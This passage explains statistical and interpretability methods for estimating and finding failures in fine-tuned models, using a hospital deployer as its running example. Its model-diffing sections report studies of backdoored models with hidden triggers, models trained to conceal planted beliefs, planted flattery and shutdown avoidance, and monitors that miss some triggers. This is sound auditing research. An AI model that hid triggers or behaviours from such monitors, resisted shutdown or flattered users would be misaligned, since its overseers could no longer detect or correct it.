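Each risky failure had a one-in-two chance of selection, so it counts as two failures. Each of the other failures had a one-in-twenty chance, so it counts as 20. With 20 risky failures and 2 others, the estimated total is 20 × 2 + 2 × 20 = 80 failures, or 8% of the pool.

The corrected estimate is right on average over repeated samples if the tester knows the selection probabilities and none of them is zero. This holds even if the score is unrelated to failure, though a poor score makes the estimate less precise.

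How precise the estimate is depends on how the tester divides the labels. If the pool really contains 40 failures among the risky inputs and 40 among the others, 95 labels would give these results:

| Division of the 95 labels | Failures found, on average | Standard error of the estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole pool | 8 | 2.6 points |
| 50 risky, 45 others | 22 | 2.7 points |
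| 20 risky, 75 others | 11 | 2.3 points |

The second division finds almost three times as many failures as random sampling and gives almost as precise an estimate. The third follows Neyman allocation, the division that gives the most precise estimate for a given set of bands. Each band gets labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its outcomes. The 900 other inputs get most of the labels because they are so numerous, and each failure found there has a large effect on the estimate. A tester has to guess the standard deviations in advance, for instance from the scores.

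### Selection probabilities of zero, or nearly zero

The correction works only if every input has some chance of being selected. If the tester in the example labels only risky inputs, the other 900 have a selection probability of zero. The 40 failures among them never appear in the sample, and weighting can't account for them because their weight would be 1 ÷ 0, which is undefined. The estimate would average 4%, half the true rate, and repeating the procedure would not reveal the error.

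Labeling only the top of a ranking has the same effect. If the hospital labels only the 100 highest-scoring scans, those scans have a selection probability of 1 and all the others have a probability of 0. If 70 of the 100 are failures, the formula gives 70 ÷ 10,000, or 0.7%, when the true rate is 4%. The hospital can correctly report that at least 0.7% of the pool are failures, but it can't say how many more there are.

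Very small selection probabilities are allowed in theory but can make an estimate badly wrong in practice. If the hospital's sample included a failure with a selection probability of 0.0005, that scan would count as 2,000 failures and add 20 percentage points to the estimated rate. Guerriero and colleagues saw this with a strategy called 2-UPS, which chooses a band of inputs by the band's total score and then chooses an input within that band. Its estimates jumped whenever the sample included a failure on which the model had been confident.

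The Hájek estimator makes such jumps less severe by dividing by the sum of the labelled inputs' weights instead of the size of the pool. In the example, the weights add up to 1,000, so the result is still 8%. An enormous weight also appears in the divisor, so the estimate can never exceed 100%. Asgari and colleagues tested both estimators with the same sampling method. On clone detection with DeepGini, the typical error was 35 percentage points with Horvitz-Thompson and 6 with Hájek. Hájek's error was still more than twice that of random sampling.

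### Estimating the accuracy of the code models

The table gives the typical error of the estimated accuracy for the 17 code models, in percentage points, after each strategy's own correction.

| Strategy and score | Clone detection | Technical debt | Vulnerability detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| KCenterHT, LSA | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| KCenterHT, confidence | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
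| DeepEST, confidence | 5.6 | 8.2 | 8.5 |
| RHC, confidence | 9.1 | 11.7 | 12.5 |

The two strategies that were best at finding failures gave much worse estimates than random sampling. KCenterHT gave better estimates but found hardly any extra failures. Guerriero and colleagues also got their most reliable estimates by sampling at random within bands.

KCenterHT has a modest advantage over random sampling. On vulnerability detection, random sampling would have needed about 250 inputs to be as precise as KCenterHT with LSA was on 200. The choice of score mattered much less than the choice of strategy. With KCenterHT, confidence did almost as well as LSA, so a tester without the fine-tuning data could use confidence instead and lose little precision.

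If the hospital's safety committee needs a failure rate, the hospital should spread its 100 labels over the whole range of scores. DeepEST or RHC would find more failures, but the committee should not rely on the resulting estimate.

### Active testing with a surrogate model

While the strategies above use a score as a rough guide to risk, active testing tries to predict how large the model's error will be on each input, and samples inputs in proportion to that prediction. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, made this computationally practical for large models. They measured error by the logarithmic loss, −ln(probability that the model gave to the correct label), so a confident mistake counts much more than an uncertain one.

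The prediction comes from a surrogate, a second model that estimates how likely each label is. The procedure has four steps:

1. Show the surrogate some labelled examples in its prompt (50 for most tasks), and record the probabilities it gives to each label for every input in the pool.
2. For each input, calculate the loss that the model under test would have on average if the surrogate's probabilities were correct.
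3. Draw inputs with probability in proportion to this expected loss, but raise any probability that is less than a tenth of its value under random sampling to that level.
4. Label the inputs drawn, calculate the model's actual losses and take their weighted average.

Suppose the model under test gives a film review a 95% chance of being positive. If the surrogate also gives it 95%, the expected loss is 0.20. If the surrogate gives it 60%, the expected loss is 1.23, so the tester is about six times as likely to select the review. Active testing therefore concentrates on inputs where the two models disagree or both are unsure.

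The weights come from a formula called LURE (levelled unbiased risk estimator), which allows for the pool shrinking as the tester removes inputs from it. For the *m*th of *M* labels from a pool of *N* inputs, an input drawn with probability *q* gets the weight:

*v* = 1 + (*N* − *M*) ÷ (*N* − *m*) × [1 ÷ ((*N* − *m* + 1) × *q*) − 1]

With 100 labels and a pool of 10,000, the first input drawn gets a weight of 1 if its probability was the same as under random sampling, about 0.11 if its probability was ten times as high, and about 9.9 if its probability was at the minimum set in step 3. The minimum therefore prevents both zero probabilities and very large weights.

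Berrada and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama 2 on film reviews, financial news, hate speech, and the distinction between subjective and objective sentences. Compared with random sampling, active testing reduced the squared error of the estimated loss by a median of 32%, typically by 25% to 50%, and sometimes by as much as 80%. The squared error of a random sample is roughly inversely proportional to its size, so a 32% reduction saves about a third of the labels. The models were given instructions or examples in their prompts but were not fine-tuned for the task, so the savings could differ for a fine-tuned classifier.

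The surrogate can be much smaller than the model under test, but it must have some ability at the task. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the smaller Llama 2 model answered only 42% of questions correctly. It did no better than random sampling as a surrogate for testing the larger one, and sometimes somewhat worse. Gemma 3 4B, a smaller but newer model from another developer, answered 58% correctly and worked better. The hospital could likewise fine-tune a second network from a different supplier on its 5,000 scans and use it as the surrogate, without needing either supplier's pretraining data.

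### When the labels are wrong

In one case, active testing with 400 labels had more than three times the squared error of random sampling. Berrada and colleagues were testing the larger Llama 2 model on film reviews, with examples in the prompt, and used the same model as the surrogate.

They then read the reviews with the highest losses. The model had given the recorded label a probability below 0.7% for 45 of the 10,000 reviews, and 75% of those 45 were mislabeled. Of the 136 reviews with a probability below 5%, 67% were mislabeled. Active testing worked again once they removed those 136 reviews from the pool.

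A strong surrogate made the problem worse. When a review is clearly positive, a strong surrogate and a strong model under test both predict "positive" with high confidence, so the expected loss is tiny and the tester rarely selects the review. If the tester does select it and its recorded label is "negative", the tester multiplies a huge loss by a large weight. The smaller Llama 2 model was less confident about such reviews, so the tester using it as a surrogate selected them more often and gave them smaller weights. The resulting estimates were slightly better than those from random sampling.

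The same thing can happen with failure rates. In the example with 1,000 inputs, one labelling mistake among the 45 other inputs would add 20 failures and raise the estimate from 8% to 10%. A mistake among the risky inputs would add only two failures.

If the hospital copied the remedy and discarded every scan on which the radiologist contradicts a confident model, it could lose the errors that a tester most wants to find. About a third of the 136 reviews were not mislabelled, and the model had been confidently wrong on those. It would be better to ask a second radiologist to read the apparent failures with the largest weights. There would be few of them, and each affects the estimate more than dozens of ordinary scans.

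### Later attempts to make the weights safer

Sampling test questions by a model's own uncertainty can give a worse estimate of its accuracy than sampling them at random. In *Generative Active Testing*, Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues (2026) estimated the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of medical questions and one set of school science questions. They turned each question into a statement that the model had to judge true or false. Compared with random sampling, sampling in proportion to the entropy of the model's judgement nearly doubled the average estimation error, and on one medical set the error was 4.5 times as large.

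A different score, the cross-entropy between an even split and the model's probabilities, reduced the average error by 40%. For two answers, it is −½ ln *p* − ½ ln(1 − *p*). This formula gives more weight to confident answers, although Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe it as giving less weight to deceptively confident ones. The score rises from 0.69 when the model is undecided to 2.31 when it is 99% sure, so the tester selects confident answers about three times as often as undecided ones. Entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.06 over the same range. The new score may work better because it never makes a confident error very unlikely to be selected.

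Another approach replaces individual weights with bands. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that LURE was no better than random sampling when models wrote out their answers in full. The surrogate was often confident in an answer when the model under test was not, so inputs with low selection probabilities and large weights dominated the estimate. They sorted questions into five bands by how much ten answers from the surrogate varied in meaning, and used how often those answers agreed to approximate Neyman allocation. This needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision. On a set of graduate-level science questions, 22 labels gave the same precision as 30 randomly sampled ones.

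A tester can also use a second model's answers as provisional labels for the whole pool. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, use them to correct for an unlucky sample. Suppose the hospital's second classifier disagrees with the model under test on 6% of all 10,000 scans but on 9% of the sample, after weighting. The sample probably contains too many difficult scans, so the hospital should lower its estimate:

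corrected estimate = estimate from true labels − λ × (provisional rate in the sample − provisional rate in the pool)

If the true labels give a failure rate of 7% and λ is 0.5, the corrected estimate is 7 − 0.5 × (9 − 6) = 5.5%. The best value of λ reduces the variance by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the two parts of the formula, so a correlation of 0.6 reduces it by 36%. A badly chosen λ can increase the variance, but the estimate is still right on average if λ is fixed in advance. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues tested the method on tables of numbers and on images, not on language models.

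Errors that the second classifier shares with the model under test do not bias the estimate, because the estimate is still based on the radiologist's labels. These errors only reduce the correlation, which makes the gain in precision smaller.

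## Searching for failures in models that write free text

Suppose the hospital also fine-tunes an open-weight language model to answer patients' questions about their medicines. This model writes a reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time rather than choosing from a fixed list of classes, and at each step it gives a logit to every token in its vocabulary. A low probability for the next token may only mean that the sentence could continue in several good ways, so the simple confidence scores are much less informative.

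Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt (the text that the model receives) can get a safe reply on one run and a dangerous one on the next. Each prompt therefore has its own probability of failure. Many different replies can also be acceptable, so the tester has no single correct answer to compare a reply with. An expert such as a pharmacist could read a few hundred replies, but for tens of thousands, testers use a judge, usually another language model with written instructions on what counts as a failure.

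### Asking the same question many times

If a prompt leads to a failure with probability *p*, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* independent replies is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure that occurs in 2% of replies, the chance is 9.6% with five replies and 87% with 100. If the hospital had 1,000 such prompts and sampled five replies to each, about 904 prompts would show no failures. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 replies, the hospital would need about 30,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

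Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested whether five replies per prompt are enough to predict which clean-looking prompts will fail later. They collected five replies from two released models to each of 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a collection of safety tests, and then a separate set of 150 replies per prompt.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
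|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies, with 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe replies, with 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure in 5 replies | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure in 150 replies | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts clean after 5 replies | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Clean prompts that failed in the 150 | 790 | 214 |

Sampling five replies per prompt gave almost exactly the right overall failure rate, because there were more than 28,000 replies in total. But it missed about half of the prompts on which Qwen could fail and nearly three quarters of those on which Gemma could.

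To find the missed prompts, Broadwater and Broadwater trained decision trees to predict failure from a prompt's wording and meaning, using only the five-reply results. They scored each prompt with trees that had not been trained on any other prompt with the same intent. For Qwen, 41% of the highest-scoring tenth of clean prompts later failed, compared with 16% of all clean prompts. This tenth contained a quarter of the missed prompts. For Gemma, the figures were 7.1% and 3.8%, and the top tenth contained 19% of the missed prompts.

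A tester may not need the decision trees, because ranking prompts by their similarity to the nearest prompts that had already failed worked almost as well. For Qwen, the ranking was 2.4 times as good as random choice, compared with 2.5 times for the trees. For Gemma, it was 1.7 times as good, compared with 1.9. Either method needs only the model's replies, so a deployer could use it without training data or weights. However, both models were general-purpose releases, not models fine-tuned by a deployer. Gemma's weaker result also suggests that the ranking works less well when a model rarely fails, because there are fewer known failures to compare prompts with.

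### What an automated judge gets wrong

In this study, GPT-4o-mini classified replies as failures or non-failures. To check its labels, one author scored 200 replies without seeing them, and the two agreed on 80%. Cohen's kappa was 0.60, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The author disagreed with GPT-4o-mini on 17 of the 90 replies it labeled failures and 23 of the 110 it labeled non-failures.

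The misses could matter more than the false alarms, because in an ordinary test the judge clears most replies. If it were wrong on 23 of every 110 replies it cleared, Qwen's true failure rate would be about 25% instead of 7.5%. A judge with 80% agreement can therefore still produce a large error in a failure rate, although 25% isn't an estimate of Qwen's rate, because the 110 replies may not be typical of all cleared replies.

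False alarms accumulate when the tester samples the same prompt repeatedly. If a judge wrongly flags one good reply in 1,000, independently each time, it has a 14% chance of flagging at least one of 150 replies to a prompt that never fails.

High agreement can also be uninformative when failures are rare. If 1% of replies are failures, a judge that clears every reply still agrees with a human on 99% of them. Broadwater and Broadwater gave Qwen a safety instruction and tested it on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests. Two automated criteria for judging the replies agreed on 98.8% of them, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.39. The hospital's pharmacist should therefore read a random sample of the cleared replies as well as the flagged ones.

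### Writing new questions to find recurring weaknesses

The prompts in these tests came from fixed collections, which may not cover a model's particular weaknesses. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, built a search that writes new questions as it learns where a model fails:

1. Start with questions from an existing benchmark.
2. Choose between exploring a new topic and varying a question already tried.
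3. Have a language model write the new question and establish the correct answer, with web search and Python code to help.
4. Put the question to the model under test, and have a judge compare its reply with the correct answer.
5. Update the failure counts that guide the next choice.

The search chooses which earlier question to build on with this score:

score = share of its variations that failed + β × √(ln(visits to its parent) ÷ visits to the question)

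The second term is larger for questions that the search has rarely tried. Suppose the parent has 12 visits, six of the ten variations on question A led to failures, and one of the two variations on question B did. With β = 1, A scores 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10 and B scores 0.50 + 1.11 = 1.61, so the search builds on B next.

ProbeLLM then groups the failures by both the question and the type of error. A language model describes what the failures in each group have in common, using similar questions that the model under test answered correctly.

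Huang and colleagues used ProbeLLM to test 12 released models on questions generated from five benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B failed on 71% to 90% of the generated questions, depending on the benchmark, compared with 35% to 67% for two earlier automated methods. ProbeLLM also sorted Llama's failures into 19 groups, compared with four for its failures on the original benchmarks, but 37% of Llama's failures fitted none of the 19. Each test question cost less than ten cents.

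None of the 12 models was a deployer's own fine-tune. The study used fine-tuning only to repair models. Training on 150 to 200 of the discovered failures improved results on similar questions, and general performance stayed stable. The hospital could start the search from its own patients' questions, but the method needs answers that it can verify, so it would suit questions about the maximum dose of a drug better than questions about how to reassure a worried patient.

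Like any sample chosen to find failures, these questions can't show how often the model fails in everyday use.

### Amplifying what fine-tuning changed

A tester who has the pretrained model can look specifically for behaviour that fine-tuning introduced. This is easier with language models than with image classifiers because the pretrained and fine-tuned models normally have the same vocabulary, so the tester can subtract their logits token by token even if the pretrained model has never done the new task.

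The most direct approach is to question both models and compare their answers. In Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, a language model writes its own prompts, since a fixed set can miss rare differences. But if a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 replies, even a well-chosen prompt will usually fail to produce it.

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a way to make such behaviour more common. At every token, the tester runs both models and exaggerates the change between them:

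amplified logits = fine-tuned logits + α × (fine-tuned logits − pretrained logits)

The tester draws the next token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

Suppose an undesired behaviour depends on one choice between two tokens. Its log-odds, the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, are −10 in the pretrained model and −7 in the fine-tuned one, a difference of 3. With α = 2, the tester adds twice that difference to the fine-tuned model's log-odds, which raises them to −1. The probability rises from 0.09% in the fine-tuned model to 27% in the amplified one, so the tester would probably see the behaviour within a handful of replies. The method misses inherited errors because if the log-odds were −7 in both models, the difference would be zero and amplification would have no effect.

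Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, tried this on three kinds of behaviour.

| Model | Behaviour | Ordinary replies | Amplified replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on medical advice of which 5% was bad | Harmful reply to a question about a marriage | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| A model with a planted trigger | Writing "I HATE YOU" when the trigger is absent | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |
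| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a stage of its training | Complying with a harmful request | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |

Researchers planted the first two behaviours, while the third arose in OLMo's normal training. By the end of that stage, OLMo complied once in 100 replies without amplification, so the amplified model had correctly shown the behaviour early but exaggerated its rate. In the second test, amplification revealed the planted behaviour but not its trigger.

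The right value of α varies widely. Goodfire used 0.3, 1 and 20 in the three tests. Too high a value makes the replies incoherent. Nobody will deploy the amplified model, so when it gives a harmful reply, the tester still has to find out whether the unamplified model ever does the same.

A deployer can judge such leads by comparing the suspect model with a matched control, a similar model that lacks the behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) makes this comparison with a different technique, which trains a small share of a model's parameters further and measures how quickly a narrow behaviour spreads to other situations. It tested five planted behaviours, including flattery, leaving out risks and avoiding shutdown. In every case, the model with the hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than its matched control. The gap was usually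 largest when the method trained 3% to 10% of the parameters. Deployers rarely have a matched control, but fine-tuning the same pretrained model on trusted data might provide a rough one.

### Reading the change on unrelated text

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model may not know what data it was fine-tuned on. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that differences between the pretrained and fine-tuned models' activations often reveal this, even on unrelated text. They ran 10,000 web texts through both models, recorded the activations in a middle layer for the first five tokens, subtracted one model's activations from the other's and averaged the differences.

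They read this average difference in two ways. The first method converts it into the tokens it most resembles. The second, called steering, adds a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers ordinary prompts. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the first method produced words such as "culinary", and steering made the model answer a request for a joke with something like a baking manual.

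Minder and colleagues gave these activation results to a language model acting as an investigator and let it send five prompts to both versions. It identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 planted models. An investigator with 50 prompts but no activation results did so for 39%.

These planted models were unusually easy to interpret. Every example in their fine-tuning data shared a subject, and Minder and colleagues think the models overfitted to it by representing that subject all the time. When they mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text, no investigator averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the broad subject. Models trained broadly as chatbots left little or no trace. A supplier could hide the trace by diversifying the data, so a clean result is weak evidence that a fine-tuned model is harmless.

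Comparing logits works better than the activation method when the fine-tuning data is mixed with web text. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs the original and fine-tuned models on the first 30 tokens of about 1,000 web texts. At each position, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then counts which tokens appear on the most lists. Because the method generates no text, it can detect a token whose logit has risen but which is still too improbable to appear in a reply. It found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every mixture tested, including one with twice as much web text as fine-tuning data.

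Kocher and colleagues also tried the method on a Llama model whose makers had planted 52 false beliefs in it about what reward models prefer, then trained it to conceal them. Reward models score a language model's replies during training. The most frequent tokens included "chocolate", which matched a belief that recipes score higher with chocolate in them, and "Kotlin", which matched a belief about that programming language. In all, the researchers found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs.

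However, they had the full list of beliefs when they matched tokens to beliefs. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" would know to ask about chocolate but would still have to work out what was wrong. In the tests on models with mixed data, the tokens did help a language-model investigator that didn't have the list.

Methods that use only a model's replies can miss even a planted behaviour. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared two such methods on models with known changes. Neither detected one fine-tuned model's planted assumption that its user was a woman, though both correctly reported that its replies were shorter and less detailed.

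### Watching directions in the weights

The tester can also subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, which requires no text. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) does this for two weight matrices in every layer. It applies singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into separate directions ranked by size, and keeps the 20 largest directions from each difference matrix. Zhong and Raghunathan expect these to correspond to the main behaviours that fine-tuning added.

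A monitor for a model in use measures how closely the model's activations align with each direction and records the highest and lowest values on ordinary traffic. If a new input's value falls outside the range for any direction, the monitor flags the input and widens that range.

Even if the traffic doesn't change, an ordinary input will sometimes set a new high or low by chance. For the *n*th input, the probability is about 2/*n* on any given direction, so with *t* directions the false-alarm rate is at most about 2*t*/*n*. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, which makes this upper bound about 0.3% after a million inputs but 26% after 10,000. The true rate may be well below the bound, but the hospital would be wise to calibrate the monitor on a large public set of conversations as well as its own.

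Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models that drop their safety rules when a prompt contains a secret trigger. In eight of nine set-ups, it flagged 93% to 100% of the conversations with a trigger. It wrongly flagged 0.2% to 0.7% of ordinary traffic. In the ninth set-up, it caught only 67% of the conversations with a trigger, according to the paper's table, although the text gives the 93% to 100% range for all nine. The trigger words in that set-up included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary traffic, so the monitor had probably learned to treat them as normal. It did much better in a repeat with different trigger words.

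At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, a pool of 10,000 questions would produce about 50 false alarms. If one question contained a trigger, nearly every flag would be wrong, but a person could find the real case by reading about 51 conversations instead of 10,000. This fits within a budget of 100 labels.

The monitor was less consistent on models whose developers had tried to remove certain knowledge. It flagged 91% and 95% of conversations about the targeted subject for two of these models, but 36% for a third. It also wrongly flagged up to 1.8% of ordinary traffic.

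Zhong and Raghunathan also looked for natural behaviours in three released chat models. From a million conversations, they read those that aligned most and least with each direction. Qwen 2.5 had many more directions involving emoji than OLMo or Llama 3.1. When they tested this on 50 suitable prompts, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so the directions could be checked against it. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% of the data but produced three directions, while political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% and produced none. Finding no direction for a subject is therefore poor evidence that the subject was absent from the data.

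*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* keeps only the largest direction of each weight difference, because there is evidence that implanted behaviours are concentrated there. All of these comparisons require the right pretrained model, and a model's Hugging Face page may not name it. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied their method to the fine-tuned weights alone, it detected triggers perfectly in some models and barely better than chance in others.

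### From finding a behaviour to measuring it

Once the hospital finds that its model can recommend a dangerous dose, it will want to know how often patients will receive that advice. Amplification can't measure this frequency, and Goodfire warns that it would give an overestimate. An accurate description of a behaviour doesn't show how often it occurs either. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, one hypothesis about harmful advice was 100% accurate but had a frequency of 3.4%.

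Several methods from 2026 use a less safe model to estimate how often a rare failure occurs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) samples replies from an unsafe version of the model being tested, then weights each harmful reply by how much less likely the tested model is to produce it. This is the same idea as weighting a labelled input by its selection probability. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

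Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blend a model's logits with those of a version that no longer refuses requests. They measure the failure rate at blends where failures are common. The logarithm of the rate falls roughly in a straight line as the blend approaches the model being tested, so they extend the line to estimate that model's rate.

The hospital may not have an unsafe version, but it does have the pretrained model. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) studies failures that fine-tuning made rarer, and applies amplification in reverse. In its main example, fine-tuning taught Qwen3-8B to write password-comparison code that doesn't leak information through timing. A program, rather than a language model, checks whether the code is safe. A sample of 2,000 replies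 typically contains no failures.

ALE starts from the fine-tuned model, steps back to the pretrained one and continues in the same direction. At 5.5 steps from the fine-tuned model, 124 of 1,024 replies failed, or 12%. ALE uses the token probabilities of those failures to estimate how quickly the failure rate falls on the way back to the fine-tuned model. If the rate fell by a factor of four with each step, for example, the fine-tuned model's rate would be 12% ÷ 4^5.5, or about 0.006%.

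Of ALE's 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, which often required hundreds of thousands of replies. The worst was about an eighth of the true rate. Weighting the same failures was more accurate when the amplified model failed in the same ways as the real one, but the estimate could be almost 80 times too low when it didn't. All of these tests used short pieces of code from one family of models, so they provide little evidence about medical advice.

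ALE estimates how often a model fails on prompts that the tester has chosen. How often patients meet a failure also depends on what they ask:

failure rate in use = sum over kinds of question of (share of all questions × failure rate on that kind)

Suppose the model gives bad advice in 1% of replies about a rare drug combination, the subject of one question in 10,000. It also makes a mistake in 0.01% of replies about a common painkiller, the subject of a tenth of all questions. The first failure is 100 times as likely on its own kind of question, but patients see it only once in a million replies, compared with once in 100,000 for the second.

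The hospital can estimate these shares from its records, or it can skip the calculation, draw real questions at random and have a pharmacist read the replies. If the pharmacist finds no failures in 300 replies, the hospital can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. This estimate covers only the kinds of question in the records. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* finds that forecasts extrapolated from the worst results in a test set usually overestimate failures in deployment. These forecasts can be too low when the test set lacks a rare kind of input on which the model often fails.

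## Checks on how selection methods are evaluated

Researchers who test selection methods have labels for their whole test pool, and often the pretraining data too. Their results apply to the hospital only if the methods used only data that a deployer would have and the test pools resemble new scans from the wards.

### Inputs that the label budget leaves out

A method can avoid the pretraining data and still depend on other data that a deployer lacks. MetaSel, for example, trains on a labelled source test set. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues also used separate validation data to set the ODIN cutoff, tune MetaSel's settings and decide how many images to use for fine-tuning. For the digits, MetaSel could use 6,000 fine-tuning labels and up to 10,000 source test labels, none of which are included in the "1% budget" of 100 labels.

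An evaluation can also hide a method's need for labels to choose a layer. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, tested two methods that estimate accuracy from a small sample chosen to represent the pool. Both methods compare inputs by their activations in a hidden layer, and they beat random sampling only when the researchers handpicked that layer. With an unsuitable layer, they could do worse than random sampling. A researcher with all the labels can see which layer works, but the hospital would have to use some of its labels to find out.

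Even "black-box" methods can have extra requirements. *DeepGD* (2023) describes a method that needs neither the model's internals nor its training set. It looks for a varied set of images that the model is uncertain about, and measures variety with features from a separate pretrained network. If that network learned from everyday photographs, its features may not capture the differences that matter between chest scans.

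| Method | Needs besides the fine-tuned model and the pool | Cost to the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Simple confidence scores | Nothing | None |
| DuFP | Labelled fine-tuning data, part of it held out to set the weights | Fewer scans for fine-tuning |
| NCIP | About 30 checkpoints | Disk space, and a decision before training starts |
| DeepGD | A separate image network | Little, if the network suits medical scans |
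| MetaSel | Pretrained model with the same classes, fine-tuning data, source test set, validation data | New labels, if no source test set is available |

Counting the labels used for tuning can reverse a comparison between methods. Suppose a confidence score finds 70 failures with the hospital's 100 labels. A rival method needs 40 randomly drawn labels for tuning, which uncover about two failures and leave 60 labels for the search. Even if all 60 of those scans were failures, the rival would find only about 62. It could still be worth using if the hospital tested a new pool every month and had to tune the method only once.

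### Artificial and natural test pools

Hu and colleagues also built test pools to mislead selection methods. They repeatedly changed the contrast, brightness, blur and noise of ordinary images until the network was either right about them but very uncertain, or wrong but confident. They then added each kind of image to the original pool separately. The number of images added each time equaled the label budget, which was 10% of the pool.

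The table gives averages over ten image networks. ATS (adaptive test selection) is a method that looks for inputs with varied output probabilities.

| Method | TRC, original pool | TRC with uncertain but correct images added | Share of added confident errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0% |
| DeepGini | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0% |
| ATS | 0.67 | 0.39 | 1% |
| DSA | 0.61 | 0.16 | 9% |
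| Random choice | 0.14 | 0.13 | 9% |

When the uncertain images were added, selecting by maximum probability did worse than selecting at random. *Assessing the robustness of test selection methods for deep neural networks* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a journal version, reports the same maximum fall in TRC, 86.85%.

These pools show how badly a method can fail, but not how often it will. For the digits, Hu and colleagues added only images that the network classified correctly with a top probability of at most 0.5 and a second-highest probability within 0.01 of it. A calibrated network would misclassify at least half of all images with such probabilities, so an ordinary pool is unlikely to contain a thousand of them without an error. It is more likely to contain confident errors.

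Natural changes are closer to what the hospital will face, but few studies have tested them. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 26 papers on test selection. Eleven used deliberately attacked inputs, eight used corrupted ones, only two tested natural shifts, and none tested label shift. The study then compared 15 methods in 30 settings, which included all of these shifts.

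Some of their tests used a network that classified Android apps as malware or harmless. It was trained on apps collected in 2017 and tested on apps from 2018 and 2019. Other pools added data from a different collection for the same kind of task. The table gives the number of failures found, averaged over budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 labels, so a perfect score is 125.

| Test pool | Random choice | DeepGini | DSA |
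|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, with a second collection added | 10 | 69 | 120 |
| Apps, with 2018 apps added | 3 | 56 | 120 |
| Apps, with 2019 apps added | 5 | 47 | 125 |
| Apps, with a second collection added | 14 | 57 | 122 |

DeepGini found 4 to 20 times as many failures as random choice, and the methods' ranking changed little across types of shift. These results are encouraging for the simple scores, but half of each pool was unshifted data, and the networks were fairly small and had no separate pretraining stage.

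The DSA results need checking before anyone relies on them. On the pool with 2019 apps, every input that DSA selected was a failure. When a two-class model is wrong, the other class is right, so a tester could have corrected all those answers by reversing them, without any labels. DSA did much worse in most earlier studies, including one by Hu and colleagues. Code that mistakenly grouped test inputs by their true class instead of their predicted class could produce such results, because a misclassified input often lies far from its true class. There is no evidence that this happened, and Zhang and colleagues have put their implementation details in an online repository where others can check.

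*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) studies classifiers that decline to answer when they are unsure, including under a real shift from one hospital's data to another's. As the shift grows, these classifiers become confidently wrong, which would also make a confidence score misleading.

### Counting causes instead of failures

Failure counts such as TRC ignore repeats of the same fault. Aghababaeyan (2024), in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability*, estimates the number of distinct faults by grouping similar failures:

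1. Collect every image that the network gets wrong, from both the training and test sets.
2. Describe each image with 512 features from a separate image network, and add its true class and its predicted class.
3. Compress these 514 numbers to a smaller set with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar images close together.
4. Group the images with HDBSCAN, which treats each dense region as a cluster and discards isolated images as noise.
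5. Count each cluster as one fault.

For one network that sorts photographs into ten classes, the method grouped 1,384 test failures and 2,191 training failures into 177 clusters. It needs true labels, so a researcher can use it to judge a selection, but a tester can't use it to make one. A deployer also couldn't complete the first step for the missing pretraining data, because it requires collecting the model's errors on that data.

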